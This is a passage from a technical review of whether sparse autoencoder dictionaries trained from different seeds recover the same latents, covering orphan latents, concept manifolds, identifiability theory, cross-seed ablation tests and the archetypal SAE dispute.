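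These triggers suggest an alternative to the different-axes explanation. English has thousands of word fragments, most of them rare, and a dictionary with 16,384 latents has room for only some. One seed might learn "Tor" and "cran" while another learns "Whit" and "div". If the model represents spelling in one region of the activation space, the unstable latents from both seeds would lie in that region and still fail to match. The width results are mixed, since wider dictionaries had a smaller unstable share in GPT-2 but a larger one in Pythia 160M. A more direct test would check whether the second SAE reconstructs words beginning with "Tor" unusually badly, which would mean it left the feature out. If it reconstructs them well with several latents that fire together, it probably chose different axes.

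Whatever their origin, unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero and measured how well the remaining ones reconstructed the activations. They also inserted the reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. Because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage on both measures.

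Rarity alone does not explain the difference, because at those average rates the 4N unstable latents fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the N stable ones. But both measures average over ordinary text, so the test can't rule out that an unstable latent matters a lot on the few tokens where it fires.

Another experiment in the study supports the same ranking. The researchers pooled latents from many seeds, built new SAEs from either the most or the least reproducible ones, and trained them briefly. The SAEs built from the most reproducible latents soon reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE. Those built from the least reproducible latents did worse than a randomly initialized SAE with the same amount of training.

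During the brief training, some of the highly reproducible latents moved to directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that these less reproducible directions can help reconstruction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all orphans are random artefacts.

### Orphans with good explanations

Paulo and Belrose found that many orphans respond to patterns that people can recognise. They generated a description of every latent in two Pythia 160M dictionaries. A language model then used each description to judge which of 200 text passages would activate the latent. Half of the passages did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and the average accuracy was 0.72. Latents shared by more seeds scored higher on average, but many latents found in only one dictionary also scored well.

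One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The cosine similarity between it and its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. The partner fired on short groups of characters inside longer words, and its description scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair because the first score was high and the second was low, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

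An orphan's partner usually responds to something else, so a failed match by direction often reflects a real difference between the two latents. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate how similar the descriptions of matched latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3.

A good description shows that a latent follows a pattern in the text, but not that the model represents the pattern as a unit. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can get high description scores. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on a particular word. The Supreme Court latent is unlikely to be noise, because noise would not follow such a specific pattern. But its description alone cannot show whether the second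 dictionary left the feature out, split it among other latents, or never had a distinct feature to find.

Comparing the reconstruction errors on Supreme Court citations would help answer this question. Neither study reports this comparison for its orphans, so we don't know what share of the orphans each explanation accounts for.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Every explanation so far assumes that a feature is a direction or a small set of directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that many concepts instead form curves or surfaces, called manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week lie on a loop, and those for colours lie on a curved surface with hue varying around it. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model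 uses the shape.

An SAE has straight directions to work with, so it can represent a loop in more than one way:

- Under *capture*, a few latents span the subspace that contains the loop, and the same ones fire for every point on it.
- Under *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the loop, and different stretches activate different latents.
- Under *dilution*, many latents with overlapping ranges fire, and no small group accounts for the whole loop.

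On artificial data, the number of active latents largely determined which of these happened. Too few led to shattering, an intermediate number to capture, and too many to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues also tested five SAE architectures on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. For example, some of the latents for years responded to the final digit, and so fired once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

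If concepts have this form, autoencoders trained from two seeds can divide the same loop at different points and both be right. An orphan would then describe a real part of a concept, but the boundaries of that part would depend on the seed. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for instability. In their main experiments they study single dictionaries, so the link to disagreement between seeds remains an inference.

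Decoder cosine is a poor guide in such cases. Suppose one dictionary has seven latents spaced evenly around a flat loop, one for each day, and a second dictionary has seven latents halfway between them. Each latent is about 26 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.90. All seven would count as shared under the matching rule, even though one dictionary has a latent for Monday and the other has one that straddles Monday and Tuesday. On a surface with more dimensions, latents that divide the same concept differently can be much further apart and count as orphans.

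In a small test with three latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder cosine did not group the latents by concept. Measures of which latents fire together, or rarely do, grouped them clearly. These measures also help to separate two of the explanations in the table, because latents that act as axes of a shared subspace tend to fire together, while latents that divide a concept into pieces tend not to.

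### When there is only one right dictionary

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which every successful dictionary must contain the same directions. If a model's activations met these conditions, a failed match would mean that at least one SAE had learned an incorrect dictionary.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most k directions from a fixed dictionary of m directions. Its main requirement, the spark condition, is that two different combinations of at most k directions never produce the same activation. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest set of directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*). The condition holds if the spark is greater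 than 2k.

The earlier example in which (5, 5) had two exact reconstructions violates this condition. So does the artificial data with 20 directions in a plane, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, and with k = 8 the condition requires every set of 16 to be independent.

If the condition holds and the data contain enough different combinations, any dictionary of m latents that reconstructs every activation exactly with at most k of them must contain the original directions, apart from their order and scale. The proof has three steps:

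1. Activations that use the same k directions fill a k-dimensional subspace.
2. With enough such activations, at least k of them must use the same k latents in the rival dictionary, so those latents span the same subspace.
3. This is true of every combination of k directions. Two combinations that share only one direction have subspaces that meet only along that direction, so the rival dictionary must contain it too.

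Hillar and Sommer's theorem assumes k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k active directions, which can be a very large number. For 16 directions with three active, the setting in which Song and colleagues got near-perfect recovery from 50,000 examples, it is 2,240. For the GPT-2 dictionaries with 16,384 latents and 64 active, it is more than 10¹⁸⁰. Far fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem guarantees nothing for an SAE trained on a billion tokens.

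*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* has a related theorem that makes much the same assumptions about atoms as the recovery principle, but also compares dictionaries of different sizes. If those assumptions hold, no other exact dictionary can use fewer active latents, and an exact dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes have at least twice as many active at once. A larger dictionary with the same number of active latents can still differ, which fits the disagreement that Song and colleagues found when SAEs had spare capacity. The paper notes that such a strong conclusion could also count as evidence against the assumptions, since real SAEs vary.

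### Why trained SAEs fall short

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training brings SAEs closer to meeting the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, because it fixes the number of active latents and reduces reconstruction error. But that error never reaches zero. The main GPT-2 dictionaries leave about 11% of the variance unexplained, and two dictionaries can miss different parts of it. The right k for a language model is also unknown.

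Training can also miss a dictionary that could be recovered from the data. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time, so the spark condition almost certainly held. They gave ordinary TopK SAEs the correct width and k, but the learned latents had a mean cosine of only 0.48 with their matching true directions. A modified SAE that learns its latents in a fixed order reached 0.81 on the same kind of data, so the data contained information that ordinary training failed to use, perhaps because it settled in one of the loss's many local minima.

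*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to the encoder. An SAE computes all its scores in one pass, and these are often not the best scores for its dictionary. Training then adjusts the dictionary to fit those scores. On artificial data with 3,072 true directions, a TopK SAE's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the true scores. Searching for the best scores for each activation, with the dictionary unchanged, raised the correlation to 0.95.

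With 12,288 true directions and as many latents, the search made no difference because the dictionary was wrong: its mean cosine with the true directions was 0.18, close to chance. Choi and colleagues then searched for the best scores throughout training, made two smaller changes, and recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings. Across these settings, methods whose dictionaries disagreed more between seeds tended to recover the true directions less well (a correlation of 0.90). So when true directions exist, widespread disagreement is usually a sign that the SAEs have missed them.

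On activations from real vision and language models, the gain was much smaller. Agreement between dictionaries was 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE designs, and agreement between scores was 35.9% higher.

### What it would mean for an SAE to be identifiable

Agreement between scores matters because two SAEs can have nearly the same dictionary and still use it differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore include both in their definition. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE model is nearly identifiable if some renumbering of the latents, which may also flip their signs, satisfies

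‖f(x) − Π f′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every activation x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

Here Π is the renumbering, and ε_z and ε_D are the allowed differences in scores and directions. The definition sets no limit on either difference, so in practice it measures how closely two SAEs agree rather than whether they match. Because it doesn't refer to true features, two SAEs could satisfy it perfectly by making the same mistake. But if they fail it badly, they cannot both have found the model's one true set of features.

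Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries there is always another encoder that reconstructs equally well but fires different latents. They also prove that both the dictionary and the scores become nearly identifiable under four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is low.
- Latents that are active on the same or on randomly paired inputs point in clearly different directions.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
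- The strengths of the active latents vary freely.

In their results for Pythia 160M, ordinary SAEs fell well short of this ideal. Two TopK dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a mean matched cosine of 0.81, but after matching, only about 23 of the 40 latents active in each SAE on a typical token were common to both. That is an overlap of 0.40 (23 of the 57 active in either). Allowing negative scores raised the mean cosine to 0.87 and the overlap to 0.63. One reason may be that ordinary SAEs need two opposite latents to represent a property that varies in both directions along one line.

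A more powerful encoder, which refines its scores over five steps, made SAEs almost perfectly identifiable on the simpler of two artificial datasets. On Pythia it gave the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement, with a mean cosine of 0.80 and an overlap of 0.38. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, because training does not reach the best solution. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions. If Bhalla and colleagues are right about curved concepts, better training could make the reconstructions more accurate, but the boundaries between latents could still depend on the seed.

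## Whether matched latents have the same effect on the model

Researchers often remove a latent to test its effect on the model, or add its direction to steer the output. Repeating such an experiment with a second dictionary only makes sense if the matching latent has the same effect. A similar decoder direction does not guarantee this, because the effect of removing a latent also depends on when and how strongly it activates.

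### Four levels of agreement

Two latents can agree at any of four levels:

- **Direction:** their decoder directions have a high cosine.
- **Firing pattern:** they fire on the same tokens, in similar proportions.
- **Contribution to the layer:** they add nearly the same vector to each token's reconstruction. This requires similar directions, firing patterns and overall strength.
- **Effect on the output:** removing either one changes the model's output in nearly the same way.

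The two HNMT antibodies described earlier likewise agreed at one level and not at another.

Using a small artificial model with known features, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, showed that a latent can match a feature's direction yet never fire when the feature is present. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some latent's decoder direction. The matching latent never fired when the feature was present for 2 of the 22 recovered features in a well-trained SAE, and for 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one.

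Some of these latents had a cosine of almost exactly 1 with their feature. Bal traces such cases in well-trained SAEs to pairs of features that the model stores in opposite directions. Under a rule that ignores the sign, a latent for one feature looks like a perfect match for the other, even though it never fires on that other feature. This is another reason to keep the sign when matching. The same latents could still steer the model, so a latent that is useless for detecting a feature may still work for changing the output.

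Conversely, Choi and colleagues show a language-model latent whose cosine similarities with its matches in two other dictionaries are only 0.65 and 0.79, although all three latents respond most strongly to the same kind of text.

### Removing a latent and then its match

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li tested the fourth level on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. These models divide an image into patches and compute an activation vector for each patch, much as a language model does for each token.

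Li studied three settings: layer 6 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, layer 11 of SigLIP with 6,144, and layer 11 of DINOv2 with 3,072. In each setting, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each. Li then used Hungarian matching on decoder directions to match every sampled latent to one in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting.

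The test of a pair has three steps:

1. Subtract the first latent's contribution from every activation vector at the layer, run the rest of the model, and record the change in its output, δ.
2. Do the same with the match, using the second SAE's own scores, and record the change δ′.
3. Compare the two changes over 500 images that none of the SAEs trained on:

output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. A match with no effect would have an error of 1. A match that changes the output in exactly the right direction, but by half as much or one and a half times as much, would have an error of 0.25.

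The table gives the results. A "strong" match is one whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7.

| Setting | Active latents per vector | Strong matches | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 latents | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) | 208 |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 latents | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) | 281 |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) | 226 |

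Every pair of latents that had the same effect on the model was a strong match, but many strong matches did not have the same effect. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 20% of the pairs were strong matches and only 12% had the same effect.

The choice of 0.25 as the bound affects the three pass rates but not their order. They are 7.5%, 34% and 61% with a bound of 0.1, and 16%, 46% and 75% with a bound of 0.5.

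The passes are concentrated in certain latents. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled latents passed with their matches in all four other dictionaries. If every latent had an independent 12% chance of passing each time, the expected number passing all four would be less than one. So some latents have reproducible effects even in the setting with the lowest pass rate.

The low rate at layer 6 may have more to do with the SAEs than with the layer. They use 552 latents at once to describe each 768-dimensional vector, and dictionaries tend to agree less at such high densities. Width also affects the rate. Li developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2, where 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 latents and 70% passed with half as many.

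### What the controls rule out

Pairs could pass simply because removing almost any latent disturbs the output in much the same way. Li used three controls that make this very unlikely:

- In SAEs with random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.
- In SAEs trained on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, none of 2,560 pairs passed for SigLIP and one of 2,560 passed for layer 11 of DINOv2. Li did not train these SAEs for layer 6.
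- When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among the sampled latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

The random decoders are an easy control to beat, because the closest of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent. The Gaussian control is more demanding and resembles the one proposed earlier for decoder directions, except that Li matched latents from real activations with latents from Gaussian vectors. The result shows that covariance alone does not reproduce the effects of real latents, but it does not measure how often two SAEs trained on Gaussian vectors would agree.

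### How similar two latents need to be

Li also compared each pair's contributions at the layer itself, before running the rest of the model. Suppose that the first latent has score z on some token and its match has score z′. Since decoder directions have length 1, the squared distance between the two contributions is z² + z′² − 2zz′c, where c is the decoder cosine. Adding this up over all tokens and dividing by the sum of z² gives

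layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here ρ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of scores, and equals 1 if they fire on the same tokens in the same proportions. The ratio r is the length of the match's list of scores divided by the length of the first latent's. The same bound of 0.25 gives these results:

| Decoder cosine c | Score cosine ρ | Strength ratio r | Layer error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
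| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.38 | Fails |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.195 | Passes |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | Fails |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | Fails |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Fails |

The pair in the first row fails even though most researchers would consider both cosines high, because the formula multiplies them: 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38. Changing the strength of the match would not make the pair pass. For given cosines, the error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least √0.75, or about 0.87. In the first row, cρ is 0.81.

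Many strong matches fail partly because the usual threshold for calling a latent shared is too low to ensure that two latents make the same contribution. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if both latents fire identically.

Stricter thresholds work much better. Li fitted a rule on the development setting that predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. In the three main settings, this rule was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs. A rule that predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 pairs.

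The layer error is also much faster to compute, taking about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test. But similar contributions can occasionally have different effects later in the model. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on images that Li had not used to select it.

### Planned and later analyses

Before measuring the three settings, Li fixed the 0.25 bound, the random-decoder and Gaussian controls, the cosine rule and three comparisons. In the first comparison, matched pairs had to pass at a rate more than 10 percentage points higher than control pairs. They did in every setting, though only narrowly at layer 6.

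In the second comparison, Li tested whether the output test adds anything to the cosine rule. Li ran the output test on two halves of the images and checked whether its results agreed with each other clearly more often than the cosine rule agreed with the output test. The difference met the required margin in one setting, by a single pair, and in no setting on a fresh set of images. The planned evidence therefore does not show a clear advantage for measuring the output once strict cosine thresholds are in place.

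The third comparison was meant to show whether the latents in passing pairs also share a name. Li named latents after the labelled objects they fired on, but more than nine in ten did not fire on any one type of object often enough to get a name, so most pairs could not be compared. Among the few pairs in which both latents had names, the names agreed for all 201 passing pairs and 29 of 30 failing pairs, so in this small sample a shared name did not indicate a shared effect on the model.

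Li added the layer-error rule, the shuffled matches and the alternative bounds after seeing the planned results, so the layer-error rule's advantage over the cosine rule calls for more caution than the main pass rates. But the advantage held on a second sample of latents from the same SAEs, where the layer-error rule was wrong for 32 to 38 pairs per setting and the cosine rule for 58 to 63.

### Whether several latents can replace one

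When a match fails, the second SAE may have split the original latent into several. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's latents to the original latent's contribution. With this fit, only 2 of 2,048, 4 of 1,222 and 11 of 544 weak matches passed in the three settings. A simple split, in which the pieces add up to the original latent, therefore explains few of these failures.

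The test cannot rule out that the dictionaries describe the same plane with different axes, because it uses the same weights for every token. In the earlier example with axes turned by 45 degrees, recovering the first coordinate of the point (3, 1) requires multiplying one latent's contribution by 0.75 and the other's by 1.5. For the point (3, −1) the two weights swap, so no fixed pair of weights works for both points.

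*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that combining latents worked better than matching them one-to-one for translating an attribution graph between seeds. An attribution graph maps how latents at one layer affect latents at a later one. One-to-one matches gave a reconstruction score of 0.22, while writing each latent's vector as a combination of several vectors from the other dictionary gave 0.57.

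Much of the remaining disagreement came from the SAEs selecting different latents. For the latents selected in the first seed's graph, the combinations reproduced 0.85 of the graph's squared size. This fell to 0.47 when the second seed's graph kept only the latents it had selected itself. The second dictionary apparently contains most of the directions needed but often does not use them on the same inputs.

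### Tests outside vision models

No published study appears to have repeated Li's pair-by-pair test on a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 study, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, which compares matching methods by the effects of removing latents and substituting one for another. That would closely resemble Li's test, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not report its results.

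Steering experiments provide only indirect evidence. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to SAEs trained on Pythia 70M, the proportion of alive latents that were strictly shared rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the success rate for steering rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But they sampled latents separately from each SAE, so the experiment cannot show whether a latent and its match steer the model in the same way.

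The improvement in steering is also less certain than it looks. Jedryszek and Crook tested only latents with a valid description, which excluded 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE and none of those sampled from the other SAE. Counting the excluded latents as failures would reduce the penalised SAE's success rate from 13.0% to 8.0%.

Overall scores cannot replace a comparison of individual latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with some of their weights frozen at or near random values scored 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Two dictionaries can therefore be equally useful for editing even if few of their latents match.

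A latent may also reappear reliably but have no detectable effect. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, studied crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once, in this case Qwen3-4B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics. Latents specific to one of the two models reappeared across seeds, but in 100 paired trials, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random control of matched size. However, 100 trials may be too few to detect a small effect.

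The most direct test outside vision comes from particle physics. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained four SAEs with different seeds on a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from detector signals. They then removed latents and measured the change in a component that predicts the size of the model's error.

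One latent fired on bright events with little noise. Removing it or its counterpart raised the predicted error in all four dictionaries, clearly more than removing control latents did. A latent for noisy events had a less consistent effect. Removing it or its counterpart lowered the predicted log error by 0.059 in one dictionary but by only 0.011 and 0.015 in two others, and the fourth dictionary had no counterpart.

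Removing the whole family of noise-related latents gave much more consistent results, between −0.085 and −0.093 in all four dictionaries. So the effect of removing a property can be reproducible even when the effect of removing any single latent is not. This doesn't conflict with Li's finding that groups of latents rarely replace a failed match, because Li's groups had to reproduce the effect of one particular latent. The neutrino test is also less strict because it compares average effects, and two latents could change different events but produce the same average.

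### How far the vision results extend

The layer error formula applies to any SAE whose decoder directions have length 1, including those trained on language models. It suggests that many latents counted as shared in language models would fail Li's test. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia 160M experiment, pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72. A pair with that decoder cosine has a layer error of at least 0.48, however similarly its two latents fire.

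Even very stable latents may be close to the limit. Lim and colleagues found a median activation correlation of 0.90 between stable latents in Pythia 70M and their best matches. For latents that rarely fire, this correlation nearly equals ρ, so a rarely firing pair with the median correlation would need a decoder cosine of about 0.96 to pass.

The pass rates of 12%, 41% and 70% do not extend in the same way, because they vary too much between settings and Li's training differed from that of most language-model SAEs. The vision SAEs trained on about a million distinct vectors or fewer, repeated roughly 80 to 100 times, whereas language-model SAEs often train on a billion tokens or more. More varied data might raise agreement. But Li changed the order of the training data with each seed, while the language-model experiments described earlier kept the order fixed, which probably made their dictionaries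 easier to match.

The layer error may also be a less reliable proxy for the output error in language models, many of which have dozens of layers after the one under study. The rank correlation between the two errors was 0.98 in both layer 11 settings, where the edit passes through only one more layer, but 0.86 at layer 6 of DINOv2, where six layers remain. Density also differed between these settings, so depth may not be the only cause.

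A language-model version of the test would remove a latent and its match separately and compare how each removal changes the next-token probabilities. It would need SAEs trained from different seeds, which rules out the public Gemma 2 collection because its SAEs all share one seed.

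## When dictionaries agree for the wrong reason

Two SAEs can agree because they make the same mistake. They read the same activations, are built on the same assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions, and usually train on the same text. Two antibodies that bind different sites on a protein have fewer ways to share a mistake, but they can still both stain a related protein that carries similar sites.

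### How much a second dictionary adds

Imagine a list of patterns that an SAE might learn, half of which are real features of the model. Suppose that an SAE learns a latent for a real feature with probability 0.8 and for a spurious pattern with probability 0.3. When one dictionary contains a latent for some pattern, the probability that the pattern is real is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

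If a second dictionary makes its errors independently, both dictionaries contain a given real feature with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and a given spurious pattern with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Agreement then raises the probability that a feature is real from 0.73 to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88. But if the second dictionary has exactly the same detections and errors as the first, the probability stays at 0.73.

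Real pairs of dictionaries probably fall in between. If the second dictionary repeats a correct detection with probability d and an error with probability q, agreement multiplies the odds that a detected pattern is real by d/q.

| Relation between the dictionaries | d | q | Probability that the pattern is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent detections and errors | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Halfway between independent and identical | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
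| Identical detections and errors | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Independent detections, identical errors | 0.8 | 1 | 0.68 |

In the last row, agreement makes the pattern less likely to be real, because spurious patterns always reappear while real features reappear only 80% of the time.

More seeds do not solve this problem. Suppose that every dictionary finds the same real features, and that a third of the errors (0.1 out of 0.3) also appear in every dictionary. With more seeds, the random errors drop out and the probability that a shared feature is real rises towards a limit of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89. If detections and errors were fully independent, three dictionaries would already give 0.95.

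These rates are invented, and measuring them for a language model would require a list of its true features. But artificial data show that SAE errors can be far from independent. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with 100 true directions, the ordinary TopK dictionaries had a mean matched cosine of 0.48 with the true directions and 0.57 with each other. If two latents each have a cosine of c with the true direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other should be about c², which is lower than c. Matching raises both averages somewhat, but it doesn't explain why the dictionaries resemble each other more than they resemble the true directions, so they must share some of their errors.

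### Which changes remove which errors

The best second measurement removes the most likely causes of a shared error. The table ranks five changes by how many causes each removes, from fewest to most. Every new dictionary also uses a new seed.

| What changes | Errors it can expose | What the measurements still share |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | Directions left over from the starting weights | Text, width, sparsity rule, encoder design |
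| Training text | Latents fitted to the quirks of one collection or one data order | Width, sparsity rule, encoder design |
| Width | Omissions, splits and combinations that depend on the number of latents | Text, sparsity rule, encoder design |
| Architecture | Merging and splitting that one sparsity rule or encoder favours | Text, width, and the assumption that activations are sums of a few fixed directions |
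| Method without a dictionary | Anything caused by sparsity, by matching or by that assumption | The activations and any labelled examples |

This ranking is a judgement, and the order of its middle rows is uncertain. A large change in width would probably expose more errors than switching from TopK to BatchTopK, which changes very little.

The size of the drop in agreement cannot settle the ranking. In the informal GPT-2 experiments described earlier, changing the training text cut the share of matched latents from 55% to as little as 6%, while changing the architecture barely affected it. But part of that drop is harmless, because the new text can lack examples of real features. Children's stories, for example, lack legal citations.

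Researchers can also change several things at once, such as the seed, the text and the sparsity rule. A latent that survives all of these changes is stronger evidence than one that survives only one of them, but if it disappears, researchers will not know which change was responsible.

Even a probe can share an error with a dictionary if both depend on the same labelled examples. Suppose every legal citation in a test set contains "v." and no other passage does. A latent that fires on "v." and a probe that detects "v." would both appear to detect legal citations. Passages with "v." in other contexts would expose the mistake, but testing another dictionary on the original passages would not.

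### Dictionaries that start from the same place

Comparing separately trained SAEs can rule out only one cause of error, the random seed, and it can't do that if the SAEs share a seed. Paulo and Belrose noted that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2, share one seed. Two of them with the same dimensions may therefore agree partly because they started with the same weights.

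*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tracked a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2 2B during training. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had hardly moved from where they started. After 10%, their cosine similarities with their starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8.

Suppose two SAEs share their starting weights, and each latent has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. If the two SAEs moved a latent in unrelated directions, its two versions would still have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. If each latent's cosine with its starting direction were 0.84 instead, the two versions would have a cosine of about 0.7 and would count as shared, although the SAEs had learned nothing in common. These figures are for early training, and directions may move much further by the end.

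A shared seed can also inflate agreement between SAEs trained on different texts. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs, which learn their latents in a fixed sequence, for Pythia 70M on two text collections, the Pile and Dolma. With the same seed, dictionaries trained on different collections had a mean matched cosine of about 0.8, well above the result with different seeds. The team suspects that latents late in the sequence had barely moved from their starting directions. On its own, the 0.8 could be mistaken for evidence that the model has features that are stable across datasets.

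### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

Shared starting weights are central to a dispute over a method designed to make dictionaries reproducible. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method. Instead of letting decoder directions point anywhere, as an ordinary SAE does, it requires each one to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

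Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the team first grouped them into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centres. If C is the matrix of centres and W the matrix of weights, the dictionary is

D = WC + Λ

where Λ allows each direction a small, limited departure from the average. Training changes W and Λ but not C.

On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, SAEs with restricted directions had a mean matched cosine of 0.927 between runs, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Both types explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3% and 89.5%). Fel and colleagues attributed the agreement to the restriction on directions.

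The published pseudocode suggests another explanation for the agreement. It initialises W as an identity matrix and Λ at zero, so each latent begins at one cluster centre. If the runs share centres, their dictionaries are identical before training begins. The runs still differ in their encoder weights and data order, but the score compares only decoders.

*Ablating Archetypes* separates the effect of the restriction from that of the starting point. It uses the original team's small published DINOv2 example, which has images of rabbits, and repeats the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia 160M. The table converts the paper's distances to mean matched cosines.

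| SAE | DINOv2: cosine between runs | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: cosine between runs | Pythia: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 57% | 0.80 | 94% |
| Archetypal, starting at cluster centres | 0.76 | 54% | 0.83 | 76% |
| TopK, starting at cluster centres | 0.93 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

Ordinary TopK SAEs agreed with each other more than archetypal ones did when both kinds started at the cluster centres. In these experiments, the archetypal restriction was not needed for high agreement, and it made reconstruction worse.

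The researchers also gave archetypal SAEs random starting weights and tracked them over 50 million tokens of training on Pythia. The average cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary rose from about 0.12 to 0.65. It reached 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the restriction slowed convergence. This is the most direct test of the original explanation, but the researchers did not vary the hyperparameters, and they used one layer of one language model, whereas Fel and colleagues made their claim about vision models.

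Their other objection is that the score, cosine similarity, measures angles from the origin, so vectors that share a large average component look similar whatever else they contain. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in DINOv2. Subtracting the mean activation reduced both to about zero. Without that step, directions that stay close to the data score much higher by chance than random directions do.

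Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their activations, which would remove the mean. *Ablating Archetypes* reports that neither their public notebook nor the accompanying software library standardises them, so it is unclear how they computed the published scores. The argument about starting weights holds whether or not they standardised the activations.

Some of the evidence for archetypal SAEs falls outside the dispute. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects each and tested whether single latents could identify the objects. Because this test compares latents with known objects, a shared start cannot produce a high score merely by making two runs alike. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs averaged 95% accuracy and TopK SAEs averaged 81%. Clustering alone reached 77%, so starting at cluster centres probably doesn't account for the whole advantage.

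### Training for agreement

Other methods change the training objective so that different seeds are more likely to reach the same dictionary. This helps only if the added constraint suits the data.

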